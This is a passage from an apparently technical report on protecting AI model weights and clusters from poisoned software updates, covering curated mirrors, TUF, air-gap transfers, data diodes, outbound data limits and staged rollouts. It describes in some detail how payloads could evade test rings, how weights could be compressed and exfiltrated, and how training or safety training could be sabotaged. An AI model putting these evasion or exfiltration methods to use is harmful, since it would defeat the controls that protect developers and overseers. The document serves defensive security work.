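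It works less well for network cards in a training cluster. These cards often read GPU memory directly to save time, so poisoned firmware could copy whatever is in the areas they can reach. Encryption between GPUs would help, but according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves the direct links between GPUs unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts them.

The user-space driver and the GPU firmware handle the weights in readable form, so the operator can't isolate either one from the weights and can only restrict what leaves the machine.

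Operators can remove a vendor's code altogether by replacing it. Facebook wrote its own management-controller software and published it in 2015. In 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, published its own matrix-multiplication library for Nvidia GPUs, which can replace cuBLAS for some operations but still needs Nvidia's compiler.

Linux has an independent driver for Nvidia GPUs, called nouveau, but it still relies on Nvidia's closed firmware. *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how nouveau exchanges messages with the GSP, the processor on the GPU that runs this firmware. Operators cannot replace the firmware on a GPU that accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia.

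The SL5 draft includes a control for custom development of critical parts where the supply-chain risk is unacceptable. Under this control, developers should keep the source, build scripts and tests needed to maintain those parts. Management-controller software is a good candidate for custom development because it has great power over the host and its speed hardly matters. A replacement for cuBLAS has to be very fast on every new GPU, which makes it much more expensive to maintain.

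### Accelerators designed in-house

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, accelerators it designs itself. A company that designs its own accelerators can read and rebuild the firmware it writes, hold the signing keys, and produce reference values on separate build systems. It can also add countersigning or a public log without needing a vendor to agree.

Designing AI chips in-house still leaves outside code in the cluster. Chip designers usually license some circuits from other companies, and those can come with closed firmware. The host machines also need processors, memory and storage drives, all with their own firmware.

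Also, fewer outsiders will examine an in-house chip. IBM and university researchers could study the H100 because they could get one, but a chip that never leaves its designer's data centres gets only the reviews the designer arranges. An insider who controls both the build and the signing key would be as dangerous as an intruder at Nvidia, so the chip's designer should assign building and signing to different people and have a second team rebuild every release.

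Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips but designs neither, so Google and Amazon are vendors to it just as Nvidia is. A developer that rents accelerators may have less control than one that buys them, because the cloud provider normally decides when to install new firmware. The rental contract should therefore give the developer advance notice of each firmware version, that version's measurements, and the right to move its weights off the machines before the update.

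## Offline mirrors and curated repositories

Cooldowns, reviews and rebuilds protect a cluster only if its hosts cannot install software that hasn't gone through them. The AI developer therefore runs its own repository, applies the checks there, and blocks the hosts from reaching any other source.

### Three kinds of internal repository

| Kind | How a release gets in | When it needs the internet | What happens to a poisoned release |
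|---|---|---|---|
| Caching proxy | A machine asks for it, and the proxy downloads it and keeps a copy | Whenever someone asks for something new | The first machine to ask gets it |
| Full mirror | The mirror copies the whole public repository on a schedule | While copying | The mirror copies it with everything else, unless the public repository has already removed it |
| Approved-only (curated) repository | Someone approves it first | Only on the intake side | Hosts get it only if the reviewers missed the attack |

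An offline mirror serves the cluster without any connection to the internet. A full mirror or an approved-only repository can work this way, but a caching proxy can't.

Proxies are popular because they take little effort. KubeDojo's *Self-Hosted Container Registry* shows how to set one up in Harbor, an open-source registry program. The operator links a Harbor project to Docker Hub, the largest public source of container images, and can configure the hosts' container runtimes to redirect their requests to Harbor. This saves bandwidth, but it lets the hosts pull images that nobody has vetted. For a cluster that holds model weights, only a mirror limited to approved software makes sense.

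### The route of one package

Suppose the vendor of an invented Python library, examplelib, publishes version 2.4.1 on 1 June.

1. **Quarantine.** An intake server outside the cluster downloads the file, records its digest and stores it where no build or host can fetch it. The file stays there for the seven-day cooldown.
2. **Scanning.** Scanners look for malware and known vulnerabilities when the file arrives, and again every day, because they may learn to recognise an attack only later.
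3. **Approval.** A reviewer reads the changes since version 2.4.0, looks at the results of the rebuild and the provenance check, and approves one particular digest.
4. **Signing.** A separate machine signs that digest with the AI developer's own key.
5. **Service.** The internal repository offers the file, and an engineer updates the cluster's lockfile. Each host checks the developer's signature and the digest before installing.

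Cloudsmith, which sells package repositories, uses "quarantine" more narrowly in *What is a package cooldown policy?*, to mean an open-ended hold on a package with a known problem. It also advises giving programmers a clear message when a rule blocks a package, because a silent failure leads them to look for a way around the rule.

### Public packages with internal names

In the PyTorch-nightly attack, pip installed an attacker's package from PyPI instead of the PyTorch team's package of the same name. The same can happen to any company that writes internal packages. Suppose an AI developer has an internal package called acme-loader, at version 1.4, and an attacker uploads acme-loader 99.0 to PyPI. If the developer has configured PyPI as an extra source, pip gives neither source priority and installs the higher version, 99.0. The newer installer uv is safer by default because it stops at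 the first source that has a package with that name.

In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan reported that he had used this trick to run harmless code inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft.

The first defence is to give hosts a single source, the internal repository. That isn't enough if the repository also proxies PyPI, as many do, because the server may then supply a public package in place of an internal one with the same name. The server needs a rule that reserves internal names, such as those beginning with "acme-", and blocks outside lookups for them.

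An approved-only repository doesn't contain version 99.0, because nobody approved it. Requesting a misspelled package name, or one that an AI coding agent made up, also produces an error instead of a download.

Names are just as unreliable for container images. Camdon Theory's essay *Value of Trusted Sources* describes an innocent case involving angr, a tool for analysing programs. Its Docker Hub page had the same name and description as its GitHub project, but the image came from a different GitHub repository, which the Docker Hub page didn't mention.

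### Old versions with valid signatures

Someone who controls a mirror can do harm without forging a signature. In a rollback attack, the mirror serves an old release that has a known flaw but still carries a valid vendor signature. In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps sending an outdated list of releases, so the hosts don't detect that a fix is available.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a public specification against such attacks. Work on it began in 2009, after researchers had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF adds signed lists, called metadata, to the files in a repository and divides the signing among four roles:

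| Role | What it signs | Where the key is | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys trusted for all roles | Offline | Replacing lost or stolen keys |
| Targets | The digest and size of each file | Offline | Preventing substitution of files |
| Snapshot | The version number of every targets list | Offline | Preventing a mixture of lists from different dates |
| Timestamp | The digest and version number of the current snapshot list | Online, signing automatically | Revealing a freeze |

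Each list has a version number and an expiry date, and a role can require signatures from several keys.

At each update, a host first looks for newer root lists and then fetches the timestamp list. It compares the timestamp list's version number with the last one it accepted. If the host accepted version 412 yesterday and the mirror offers 398 today, the host rejects it as a possible rollback. It then checks the snapshot list against the timestamp list, and the targets list against the snapshot list. The host downloads the file only after these checks pass, and discards it if the digest is wrong.

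If the mirror keeps offering list number 412, the host can't distinguish a freeze from a week without updates until that list expires. The expiry date therefore limits how long a freeze can go unnoticed. It matters even more for a newly installed host, which has no earlier version number to compare against.

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to be online. A thief could use it to prolong a freeze only until the snapshot list expires, and could not use it to make hosts accept a malicious file.

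Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this regular re-signing by far the most controversial part of the framework, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. The threat seems less narrow for a cluster that holds model weights, because an attacker who already knows how to exploit a flaw benefits from every day the fix stays hidden.

### Lists that expire inside a disconnected site

Expiry dates cause trouble when software takes longer to reach the hosts than the lists remain valid. Suppose a vendor's timestamp list is valid for 24 hours and an AI developer brings updates into its disconnected site once a week:

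| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 06:00 | The vendor signs a timestamp list that is valid until Tuesday, 06:00 |
| Monday, 09:00 | The developer copies the vendor's repository, including an urgent driver fix |
| Wednesday, 09:00 | After checks and transfer, the copy reaches the internal mirror |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | A host starts its update, finds that the list expired 28 hours ago, and stops |

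All 10,000 hosts in the example cluster report a possible freeze attack, as the specification requires, and none of them gets the fix, even though there has been no attack. Disabling the expiry check or setting back the clocks would let the hosts install the fix, but would also hide a real freeze attack.

A better solution is for the site to check the vendor's lists on Monday at 09:00, while they are valid, and then issue new ones. The site runs a TUF repository with its own keys, which its hosts trust instead of the vendor's. An internal server signs a fresh timestamp list every day.

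These internal timestamps show only that a host has the newest lists available inside the site. If the weekly imports stopped, the server would keep signing and the hosts would not detect the failure. The developer can make such a failure detectable by tying the expiry of the internal targets list to the last import. On this schedule, the mirror's copy of the vendor's release information is nine days old just before the next import arrives. An expiry date 17 days after the copy was made would tolerate one missed import, but two in a row would stop updates and raise an alarm.

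A mirror also has to hold every old root list. Clients move forward one version at a time, because they check each new list with the keys in the previous one. If a client that has been offline for years has version 5 and the mirror holds only version 8, the client can't find version 6, so it keeps the expired version 5 and does not update.

### Recalling a release

When a public repository removes a poisoned release, the copies on internal mirrors remain. Cloudsmith points out that public registries have no obligation to warn people who downloaded the release, and a package that passed a scan on Monday may be flagged by Wednesday. The company says it continuously checks its customers' stored packages against new vulnerability data from sources that update several times an hour.

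A disconnected site can't query an online service for warnings about packages. Warnings are short text files, so the developer can bring them in more often than software. It can also keep a list of the site's packages outside, check new warnings against it there, and send in only the orders to withdraw affected packages. That is faster, but an attacker who obtained the list would know which software to tamper with.

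Once a warning arrives, the operator blocks the release, keeps a copy for investigators, and signs a new targets list without it. TUF's rollback protection doesn't prevent a return to an older package, because it compares the version numbers of the lists, not of the packages. If targets list 57 contained examplelib 2.4.1, list 58 can replace it with 2.4.0.

Hosts that already installed the release are harder to find. The mirror's download log may show only one download, by a build server that added the package to a container image, even if 10,000 hosts then ran that image. The operator needs three linked records: the digest of every package in each image, the digest of every image each host has run, and the dates. These records must include hosts that have since been wiped, because the malware may have stolen credentials from them first, and uninstalling the package doesn't make those credentials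 safe again.

### Iron Bank

Iron Bank is a curated repository of container images for the US Department of Defense. It belongs to Platform One, an Air Force software programme. In Federal News Network's *Platform One looks to enhance build on software factory services* (2024), the programme's product chief described the images as "Lego bricks" for modern software. Iron Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the number of images at more than 1,000, while a case study by Anchore, which supplies one of the repository's scanners, gives a figure of 1,800 base images.

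The department pays for the service, and outside organisations can also submit images. Only the owner of a commercial product may submit it, along with any open-source version. Vendors and outside contributors maintain their own images, and Iron Bank's staff maintain others.

A contributor to Iron Bank supplies build instructions and a manifest with the digest of every outside file. According to Platform One's *Getting Started*, each new image must build on an existing Iron Bank image, and its program may run as root only if the contributor justifies it. A staff member reviews the submission before publication.

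Platform One's *Understanding the Pipeline* describes an automatic process that downloads the listed files, checks their digests and builds the image with internet access blocked. The build can still get packages through proxies for PyPI, npm and two other public repositories. Platform One describes no cooldown for these proxies, so a build that installs the newest version of a Python package could presumably receive a poisoned release.

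Scanners then look for malware, known vulnerabilities, leaked passwords and unsafe settings, but don't analyse the source code. The findings go into a tracking system, where the contributor has to fix each one or justify leaving it. The process then signs the image and publishes it with a list of its components. Iron Bank rebuilds images every 24 hours to include new operating-system packages.

Platform One's *Acceptance Baseline Criteria* sets these deadlines:

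| Severity | Justify within | Fix or mitigate within | Findings tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 days | 15 days | 1 |
| High | 10 days | 35 days | 4 |
| Medium | 30 days | 180 days | No number given |
| Low | 60 days | 360 days | No number given |

The 15 days allowed for a critical flaw are more than twice RAND's SL3 deadline of seven days. The daily rebuild should deliver operating-system fixes much sooner, but a fix for the application itself has to wait for the contributor.

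Iron Bank used to wait for the justifications as well before publishing an update. Under the rules in its *ABC/ORAs*, an update now becomes available as soon as the automatic process succeeds. An image that misses the deadlines is labeled "Non-Compliant" but stays in the repository. Fixes reach users faster, but users can also download an image whose findings nobody has reviewed.

Iron Bank states that it does not "authorize or approve containers at this time" and leaves that decision to the organisations that use them. Ping Identity (2026), which sells login software, nevertheless advertised "Iron Bank approval" for its containers. Camdon Theory's *Iron Bank* questions the official term "hardened" and suggests "vetted" instead, then asks who does the vetting and what they vet.

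Iron Bank rebuilds its container images every night, but the software inside may arrive as a finished binary. A backdoor in that binary, like the one in Orion, would be copied into each new image. The Camdon Theory essay on trusted sources accepts this limit and describes the main benefit as being able to find the build instructions for every image. Images in Platform One's *Verified Publisher Program* lack even that benefit, because invited vendors submit finished images that Iron Bank scans but does not build.

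### Delays and leftover vulnerabilities

A nightly rebuild helps only if it succeeds. Under Iron Bank's *End of Life and Archive Policy*, a project whose builds keep failing counts as abandoned after 180 days, and Iron Bank archives it 14 days later. Iron Bank hides archived images from public view but keeps them available for download because some programmes can't move to a newer version. Maintainers no longer have to justify vulnerabilities in archived images.

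The University of Cambridge's *Container image deprecation policy* is stricter and removes retired images from the registry after three months. An AI developer can combine the two by keeping old images in an archive that its hosts can't reach, so that investigators could still examine them after a recall.

Much of the criticism of leftover vulnerabilities comes from companies with products to sell. Threat Intelligence's *Iron Bank's Weak Link* cites a Chainguard comparison that found fewer known vulnerabilities in Chainguard's own images than in Red Hat's base images. RapidFort's *Iron Bank* advertises a pilot with 25 images that typically have 60% to 80% fewer vulnerabilities than the community versions. Such counts are a poor measure of danger because many listed flaws are in code that the application never runs. Anchore's case study mentions the time Platform One's staff lost on false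 positives.

Elsewhere in the department, some vendors waited six to eight months or longer for the Army to evaluate their software, according to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*. In October 2026, the Army launched an automated system that it says can do this in minutes.

### Commercial repositories

Docker, the company behind Docker Hub, offers a free catalogue of hardened images. Paying customers can add their own files to an image, and Docker rebuilds, signs and publishes the result whenever those files or the base image change. Iron Bank expects contributors to do much of this maintenance themselves. Chainguard sells a service similar to Docker's for more than 1,200 applications and languages, and has placed some of its free images, including one for PyTorch, in Iron Bank.

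Automatic rebuilding delivers security fixes quickly, but every rebuild is a new release that nobody at the AI developer has checked. An image that changes daily has about 30 digests a month. The developer should select one at a time, copy it into its own repository and put it through the same cooldown and review as any other release. An offline cluster needs that copy anyway. Iron Bank is so far available only at the department's lowest information level, so teams on more sensitive networks have to carry the images in.

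### The mirror as a target

A curated repository concentrates trust. An attacker who took it over could send malicious software to all 10,000 hosts with the developer's approval attached. The hosts also remain exposed to any attack by a vendor that the reviewers miss, so a badly protected repository could leave the cluster less secure than it was without one.

The developer can reduce the damage by giving the server as little power as possible. If the signing keys are on other machines, an intruder on the server can withhold updates but can't change them. Approvals should require signatures from two people, each with a key on a separate hardware device. These devices are much harder to copy than the tokens used to bypass LiteLLM's two-person rule in October.

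Repository programs have had serious flaws. In 2019 researchers disclosed that anyone able to register an account on some versions of Harbor, the program Iron Bank uses for its registry, could become an administrator. In 2024 Sonatype fixed a flaw in its Nexus repository manager that let people read files on the server without logging in. These programs are vendor software too, and need the same pinning, review and patching as the software on the cluster.

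The intake server is at even greater risk because it constantly opens untrusted files. Attackers can also get in through its scanners, as they got into LiteLLM through Trivy in March. The developer should rebuild the server often from a clean image and keep all cluster passwords and signing keys off it.

Attackers could also recognise the intake server by its internet address. The Camdon Theory essay warns that an attacker could serve a clean file 99% of the time and a malicious one when the request comes from Iron Bank or a military network. An AI developer can guard against this by downloading each release again through an unrelated network, such as a server rented under another name, and comparing the digests.

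## Carrying updates across an air gap

Hosts in an air-gapped cluster can install only what someone carries in or sends over a one-way link. This gives the AI developer one place to check everything that enters. If reviewers approve a poisoned release, though, its malicious code still enters with the rest of the batch.

### The transfer procedure

Suppose the developer has approved version 2.4.1 of examplelib, the invented package from the previous section, and sends a batch of updates into the isolated site each week.

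| Step | What people do | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signed list | Two people check a numbered list with the digest of every file in the batch, and each signs it with their own key | Someone adding, swapping or removing a file later, or sending an old batch again |
| 2. Clean import station | They prepare the batch on a computer that does nothing else, has no internet access and starts from a fresh copy of its system each time | Malware spreading from an office computer or surviving from an earlier batch |
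| 3. Scanning | Scanners from at least two companies examine a copy of the files | Known malware that one of the scanners misses |
| 4. Two-person handling | Two people stay with the disc from the moment they write it until the site has read it | One insider swapping the disc |
| 5. Single-use media | They use a blank disc, and the site destroys it afterwards | Stolen data leaving on the same disc |
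| 6. Check inside | A receiving machine checks the signatures, the batch number and every digest, and rejects the whole batch if anything is wrong | Tampering or damage on the way |

The scanners should run on a machine that cannot write to the disc, in case an attacker gets in through one of them.

Write-once optical discs are safer than USB drives for carrying updates. A USB drive contains a small processor with its own firmware, and researchers showed in 2014 that altered firmware can make a drive register as a keyboard and send commands. A disc has no processor. The largest write-once Blu-ray discs hold 128 gigabytes, enough for most weekly batches.

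The SL5 draft asks for less human checking than this. Thiergart and colleagues require a person to review incoming data only if an automatic detector has flagged it or failed to process it, and they allow reviewers to check a sample when there is too much to review. A file that passes the detector gets no human review, so the developer needs a separate rule for software. The draft also usefully asks developers to record which version of the detector screened each item, so that they can rescan old imports when the detector improves.

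### Data diodes

A data diode is a network device that can physically pass data in only one direction. It can replace the disc in step 5. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes one built from two fibre-optic converters and a splitter for about $70. Some commercial models cost more than $100,000. The receiving converter in the $70 version cannot send anything back because its transmitting port is covered with tape.

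A data diode has no physical connection in the reverse direction, so no software flaw can make it send data that way. A firewall set to allow traffic in one direction is much weaker, because an attacker who finds a flaw in its software can change the rules.

The protection depends on which way the diode points:

- **Outward.** A nuclear power plant can send readings to its offices through a diode, and nobody can send commands back through it.
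- **Inward.** A classified network can receive files through a diode, and nothing can leave that way, even if an attacker controls every machine inside.

Software updates need a data diode that lets data flow only into the cluster. The diode protects the secrecy of the weights, but it doesn't block a compromised release.

One-way traffic also makes transfers less reliable, because the receiver can't request lost data again. Story and den Besten found that 99.99% of their losses happened because the receiving program was too slow. With netcat, a common program for sending data, about one transfer in 16 failed. Programs that send extra data to make up for losses did much better once the researchers had found suitable settings. The digest check in step 6 detects an incomplete file, but the diode can't carry the result back to the sender, so someone inside has to read it off a screen and phone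 the people outside.

The researchers' test machines were also connected by an ordinary cable for remote control. That was fine in a laboratory, but on a real cluster one forgotten management cable would let data bypass the diode.

### Malware that has crossed air gaps

Attackers have been reaching isolated computers for at least 18 years.

| Malware or group | Route | Purpose | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
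| Agent.btz | An infected USB drive in a US military laptop in the Middle East | Espionage | In 2008, US analysts noticed it trying to contact its controllers from a classified network |
| Stuxnet | USB drives | Damaging uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran | In 2010, a Belarusian antivirus company examined a customer's computer that kept restarting |
| Flame | USB drives and local networks | Espionage, mostly in the Middle East | In 2012, Kaspersky found it while looking for other malware |
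| ProjectSauron | Specially prepared USB drives | Espionage | Kaspersky and Symantec described it in 2016, after about five years of use |
| Ramsay | Infected documents and programs | Collecting documents | ESET, a Slovak security company, described it in 2020 |
| GoldenJackal | USB drives | Stealing files from governments | ESET described the thefts in 2024; the earliest dated from 2019 |
| Ruby Jumper | A malicious file on a connected computer, then USB drives | Surveillance | Zscaler, a US security company, found it in December 2025 |

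Flame is the closest case to a poisoned update. An infected machine could offer other machines on its local network a fake Windows update, with a forged certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. The forgery exploited a weakness in MD5, the old hash function that some reviewers in the earlier experiment failed to recognise as unsafe. Microsoft never published the file, so a host that accepted only files whose digests were on its owner's signed list would have rejected it, however convincing the certificate.

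GoldenJackal took data from isolated European government systems on at least three occasions, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. Nobody has established who the group works for.

*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) attributes the Ruby Jumper attack to a group backed by North Korea. One of the attack's programs used removable drives to pass commands in and files out, and another spread the infection to other isolated machines (The Hacker News, *ScarCruft Uses Zoho WorkDrive and USB Malware to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*, 2026). The attack began when someone opened a file on an ordinary connected computer. A clean import station is meant to keep such computers out of the transfer.

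ESET compared 17 sets of malware built for air-gapped networks, found over 15 years. *Jumping the air gap* (2022), by ESET's Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, defines such malware as a hidden offline link between an isolated system and the attacker. All 17 used USB drives and attacked only Windows, according to SecurityWeek. Vumetric's *Researches Detail 17 Malicious Frameworks Used to Attack Air-Gapped Networks* (2021) quotes ESET's researchers as saying that the drives moved data both in and out in every case.

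This is a good argument for banning reusable drives. If every disc enters once and never leaves, malware that depends on a drive going back and forth has no route back out. Most GPU clusters run Linux, but the Windows result gives little reason to think they are safer, because it reflects what the victims used. The definition also excludes malware that never reports back, so the comparison can't show how often attackers have sabotaged isolated systems.

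### Getting in and getting out

A thief who wants model weights has to get code into the cluster and then get data out, and the first step can succeed without the second. Schneier's *Ramsay Malware* reports that ESET could not work out how the attackers behind the Ramsay malware retrieved the documents it had collected. The malware may have used a component that nobody has found.

Malicious code can sabotage a cluster without sending any data out. Stuxnet reported back to its makers from infected computers that had internet access, but it could damage the centrifuges without a connection. A poisoned release could carry all the instructions it needs to spoil a training run or weaken a model's safety training. Eclypsium, which sells firmware protection, has worked with Nvidia on a demonstration of a similar attack. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) states that a compromise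 of the underlying infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Neither a diode nor a limit on outgoing data helps against such an attack, so it has to be stopped by the checks made before an update enters the cluster.

Regular updates also give the attacker a way to send new instructions to malware that is already inside. A later release from the same vendor could carry them in a harmless-looking file. The attacker wouldn't know whether the instructions had arrived, but may not need to know if the goal is sabotage.

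Data can leave a cluster in more ways than its network diagram shows. The model's answers go to users, logs go to engineers, and broken storage drives go back to their makers under warranty. Operators can easily close the last route by destroying the drives on site and buying replacements.

Researchers have also demonstrated many exotic routes. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one that changes how a computer supplies power to a charging phone. ESET's blog WeLiveSecurity (2021) noted that no publicly disclosed attack had yet used such techniques. They are usually slow. At an assumed 1,000 bits a second, a terabyte would take about 250 years to send. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only a quarter of a second, and a thief who had already copied the encrypted weights would need only the key.

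### A worked example of an outbound limit

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network. This holds even for unknown malware, so limiting outbound data is unusually valuable against poisoned releases. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses such limits.

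The SL5 draft makes a limit of this kind the last line of defence for its Weight Enclaves. Hardware has to enforce the limit, since a compromised update could change one set in software. The draft gives no figure for the limit and lists it as an open question.

The shortest possible time for a theft is:

time = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × outbound limit)

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief who accepts a somewhat worse copy may compress them first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns of this, so the last column is based on an assumed compression factor of 20, which reduces the weights to 50 gigabytes.

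| Outbound limit | Full weights | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 46 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 15 months |

These times assume that the thief gets the whole connection and nobody notices. Legitimate traffic would slow the theft, and monitoring might end it. But if the same weights sit in ten enclaves, malware in all of them could send a different part from each and finish in a tenth of the time. The developer should therefore set a single limit on all copies combined.

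At 100 kilobits per second, the model could still send out about 3,100 tokens a second, assuming four bytes per token. That is roughly 200 million words a day, which is plenty for a research group that reads the results but far too little for a public service. If each of the example cluster's 10,000 hosts produced 1,000 tokens a second, sending out the answers would require 320 megabits per second. At that rate, sending out the full weights would take seven hours, and the compressed weights 21 minutes.

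Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. Otherwise, the developer needs other controls. They suggest reducing the output, for example by sending only the answer without the model's intermediate reasoning. Compressing the text also helps, because ordinary language shrinks far more than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further and proposes that the most capable model answer only short questions from a weaker model outside, which then writes the full text.

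*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also suggests requiring every outgoing message from a public service to match an incoming request. Malware then couldn't start a transfer by itself, but an attacker with a user account could still send the requests.

Even a strict limit on the outbound data rate does not protect small secrets. At 100 kilobits per second, ten megabytes of training code would get out in 13 minutes, and the draft lists such code among the assets to protect.

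Physical media can also carry data out. Schneier (2016) reports in *Yet Another Government-Sponsored Malware* that ProjectSauron's drives reserved several hundred megabytes for stolen data. At 300 megabytes a trip, a terabyte would take more than 3,000 trips, but an insider with an ordinary two-terabyte drive could take it in one. Under the draft, large transfers between enclaves go on encrypted drives because they would take years within the network limit. The draft requires two people to authorise operations on weights, and the keys should travel separately from the drives.

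### RAND's inference data centre

An AI developer can avoid most of the update problem by rarely changing the software. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that only run finished models and are meant to meet SL5. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes. A service that answers questions needs traffic in both directions, so it needs at least one diode each way, which lets the operator check and limit each direction separately.

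RAND also calls for formally verified protocols between the separate parts. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. It takes a lot of work and is best suited to small programs, so RAND keeps the number of features to a minimum. A proof would not catch mistakes in the specification itself or flaws in an unverified GPU driver.

RAND says the design's limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access rule out general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes what seems to be the same line of work. Its design accepts delays and interruptions, and has few staff on site. Comer and Young argue that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential.

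In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It now says that developers can build these facilities with proven technology, which is consistent with its earlier judgment because the new design protects a facility that does far less. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so nobody has yet shown that a working facility can withstand attacks by a state.

Leaving the software unchanged removes the weekly chance of importing a poisoned release. But it makes the first installation much more important, because a backdoor in it would stay, and so would every flaw discovered later. Attackers would still need a way to reach those flaws. A later section covers urgent patches for isolated systems.

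*AI Security Priorities* (2026) applies the same idea to the chip. It suggests an accelerator that can only run finished models, with a separate memory for the weights that accepts data once and has no path for copying them out. This would make it much harder for malicious driver code to steal the weights. The chip would also need protection against physical attacks by states, and leading firms expect that protection to take 18 months to four years to develop.

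### Research clusters

Researchers can't work with fixed software because they change their training code many times a day and often want a package that came out last week. If 200 researchers each changed their code five times a day, the developer would have to test and sign 1,000 changes daily before they could run in an enclave, which is too many to carry in on discs with two people watching.

Most of these changes, however, are the developer's own code. Researchers can write that code inside the isolated network, so it never has to cross the air gap. The vendor software on the example cluster has only about 70 updates a week, which fit into one batch. A researcher who needs a new package might wait two weeks for the cooldown and the next transfer. Stocking the internal mirror with widely used packages in advance would make these waits less common.

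The SL5 draft allows unreviewed code outside the enclaves, which is enough for experiments that don't need the protected weights. Fine-tuning and research into a model's inner workings need the weights, so they have to happen inside the enclaves, where the draft bans interactive coding. The ban will hinder such research, which often consists of trying something, looking at the result and trying something else.

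Current practice is a long way from this. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A careful transfer procedure for the cluster does little to protect the weights while a copy is on a laptop that installs updates directly from the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

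## Staged rollout, and vendor updates that cannot be staged

An update that has passed every earlier check can still crash the hosts or carry an attack that the reviewers missed. In a staged rollout, the operator installs the update on a few machines and watches them before updating the rest. The operator can do this only if it controls when updates are installed, and some vendors install theirs without asking.

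### Three rings for the example cluster

Engineers use the term "rings" for the groups of machines that receive an update one after another. The example cluster could have three:

| Ring | Hosts | Weights on the hosts | Wait before the next ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 20 | Only those of a publicly available model | 2 days |
| First production | 100 | The developer's own | 2 days |
| Rest | 9,880 | The developer's own | None |

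The waits add up to four days, so RAND's seven-day deadline for critical fixes leaves three days for review. Running a public model gives the test hosts a realistic workload without exposing secret weights. The test ring also needs a server that records every connection attempt and imitates the internet's responses, because some malware does nothing until it detects an internet connection.

The staff watch for faults and for signs of an attack. Faults include crashes, GPU errors, slower training steps, and results that differ from those of the same job on the old version. Signs of an attack include a lookup of an unfamiliar domain name, a program that has never run on these hosts, or a process that opens files it does not need.

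The operator should decide in advance what will stop the rollout. One unexplained connection attempt should be enough, but crashes need a higher threshold because healthy hosts sometimes crash too. Suppose a healthy host has a 0.5% chance of crashing on any given day. The first production ring would then average about one crash over two days, and stopping at the fourth crash in that period would halt about 2% of harmless updates.

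To roll back a faulty update, the operator restarts each host from its previous system image. Some devices don't accept older firmware, so the operator should identify them before updating the first ring. After an attack, the operator also has to disconnect the affected hosts, keep one for investigators, wipe the others and replace every credential they held.

### The chance that test hosts reveal a payload

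The payload is the part of a poisoned release that does the harm. Suppose it acts on each host with probability p during the test, independently of the other hosts, and the staff notice whenever it acts. It stays hidden only if it does nothing on all n hosts, so the chance of discovering it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| p | 20 test hosts | First two rings (120 hosts) | Hosts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
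| 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 70% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 11% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 29,956, more than the cluster has |

A small test ring is therefore good at finding faults that affect many hosts, as a broken driver usually does. But an attacker can choose a low p. Suppose the payload picks a random number at startup and acts on only one host in 2,000 (p = 0.05%). The first two rings would have a 5.8% chance of revealing it. Across all 10,000 hosts, it would have a 99.3% chance of acting on at least one, and each host has enough GPU memory for a complete copy of the weights.

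For the same reason, the first production ring limits the damage from a crash much better than it limits theft. A payload that acts there has already reached the real weights.

### Payloads that wait or recognise their target

If the payload does nothing during the test, p is zero and the formula gives zero for any number of hosts. The SolarWinds backdoor's dormant period of up to two weeks would have outlasted this four-day rollout. The operator could set the clocks on some test hosts forward by a month, which might trigger a payload that waits for a date, but malware can also measure time in other ways, such as by counting how long the machine has been running.

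A payload can also check for signs of the real cluster. The operator can give test hosts the same kinds of names, folders and accounts as production hosts, but can't easily imitate the size of the cluster. In a large training job, each program normally has a count of how many others are taking part. To sabotage only the largest training runs, an attacker could make the payload stay inactive until it runs in a job with at least 1,000 GPUs, so the test ring, which has 160, would not trigger it.

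Staging therefore protects well against accidents and clumsy malware, but poorly against an attacker who has prepared for it. Against that attacker, the operator has to rely on review, rebuilding and limits on outgoing data.

### Training jobs that need matching software

Updating even a small ring of hosts can disrupt a large training job. Thousands of hosts exchange results after every step, so one slow host delays them all, and if one restarts, the whole job usually has to stop.

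Suppose a single job uses all 9,980 production hosts, each update takes 15 minutes, and there are no spare hosts:

| How the operator updates the production hosts | Stops | Host-hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | About 2,500 |
| 100 hosts, then the rest | 2 | About 5,000 |
| 100 hosts, then the rest in 20 batches | 21 | About 52,400 |

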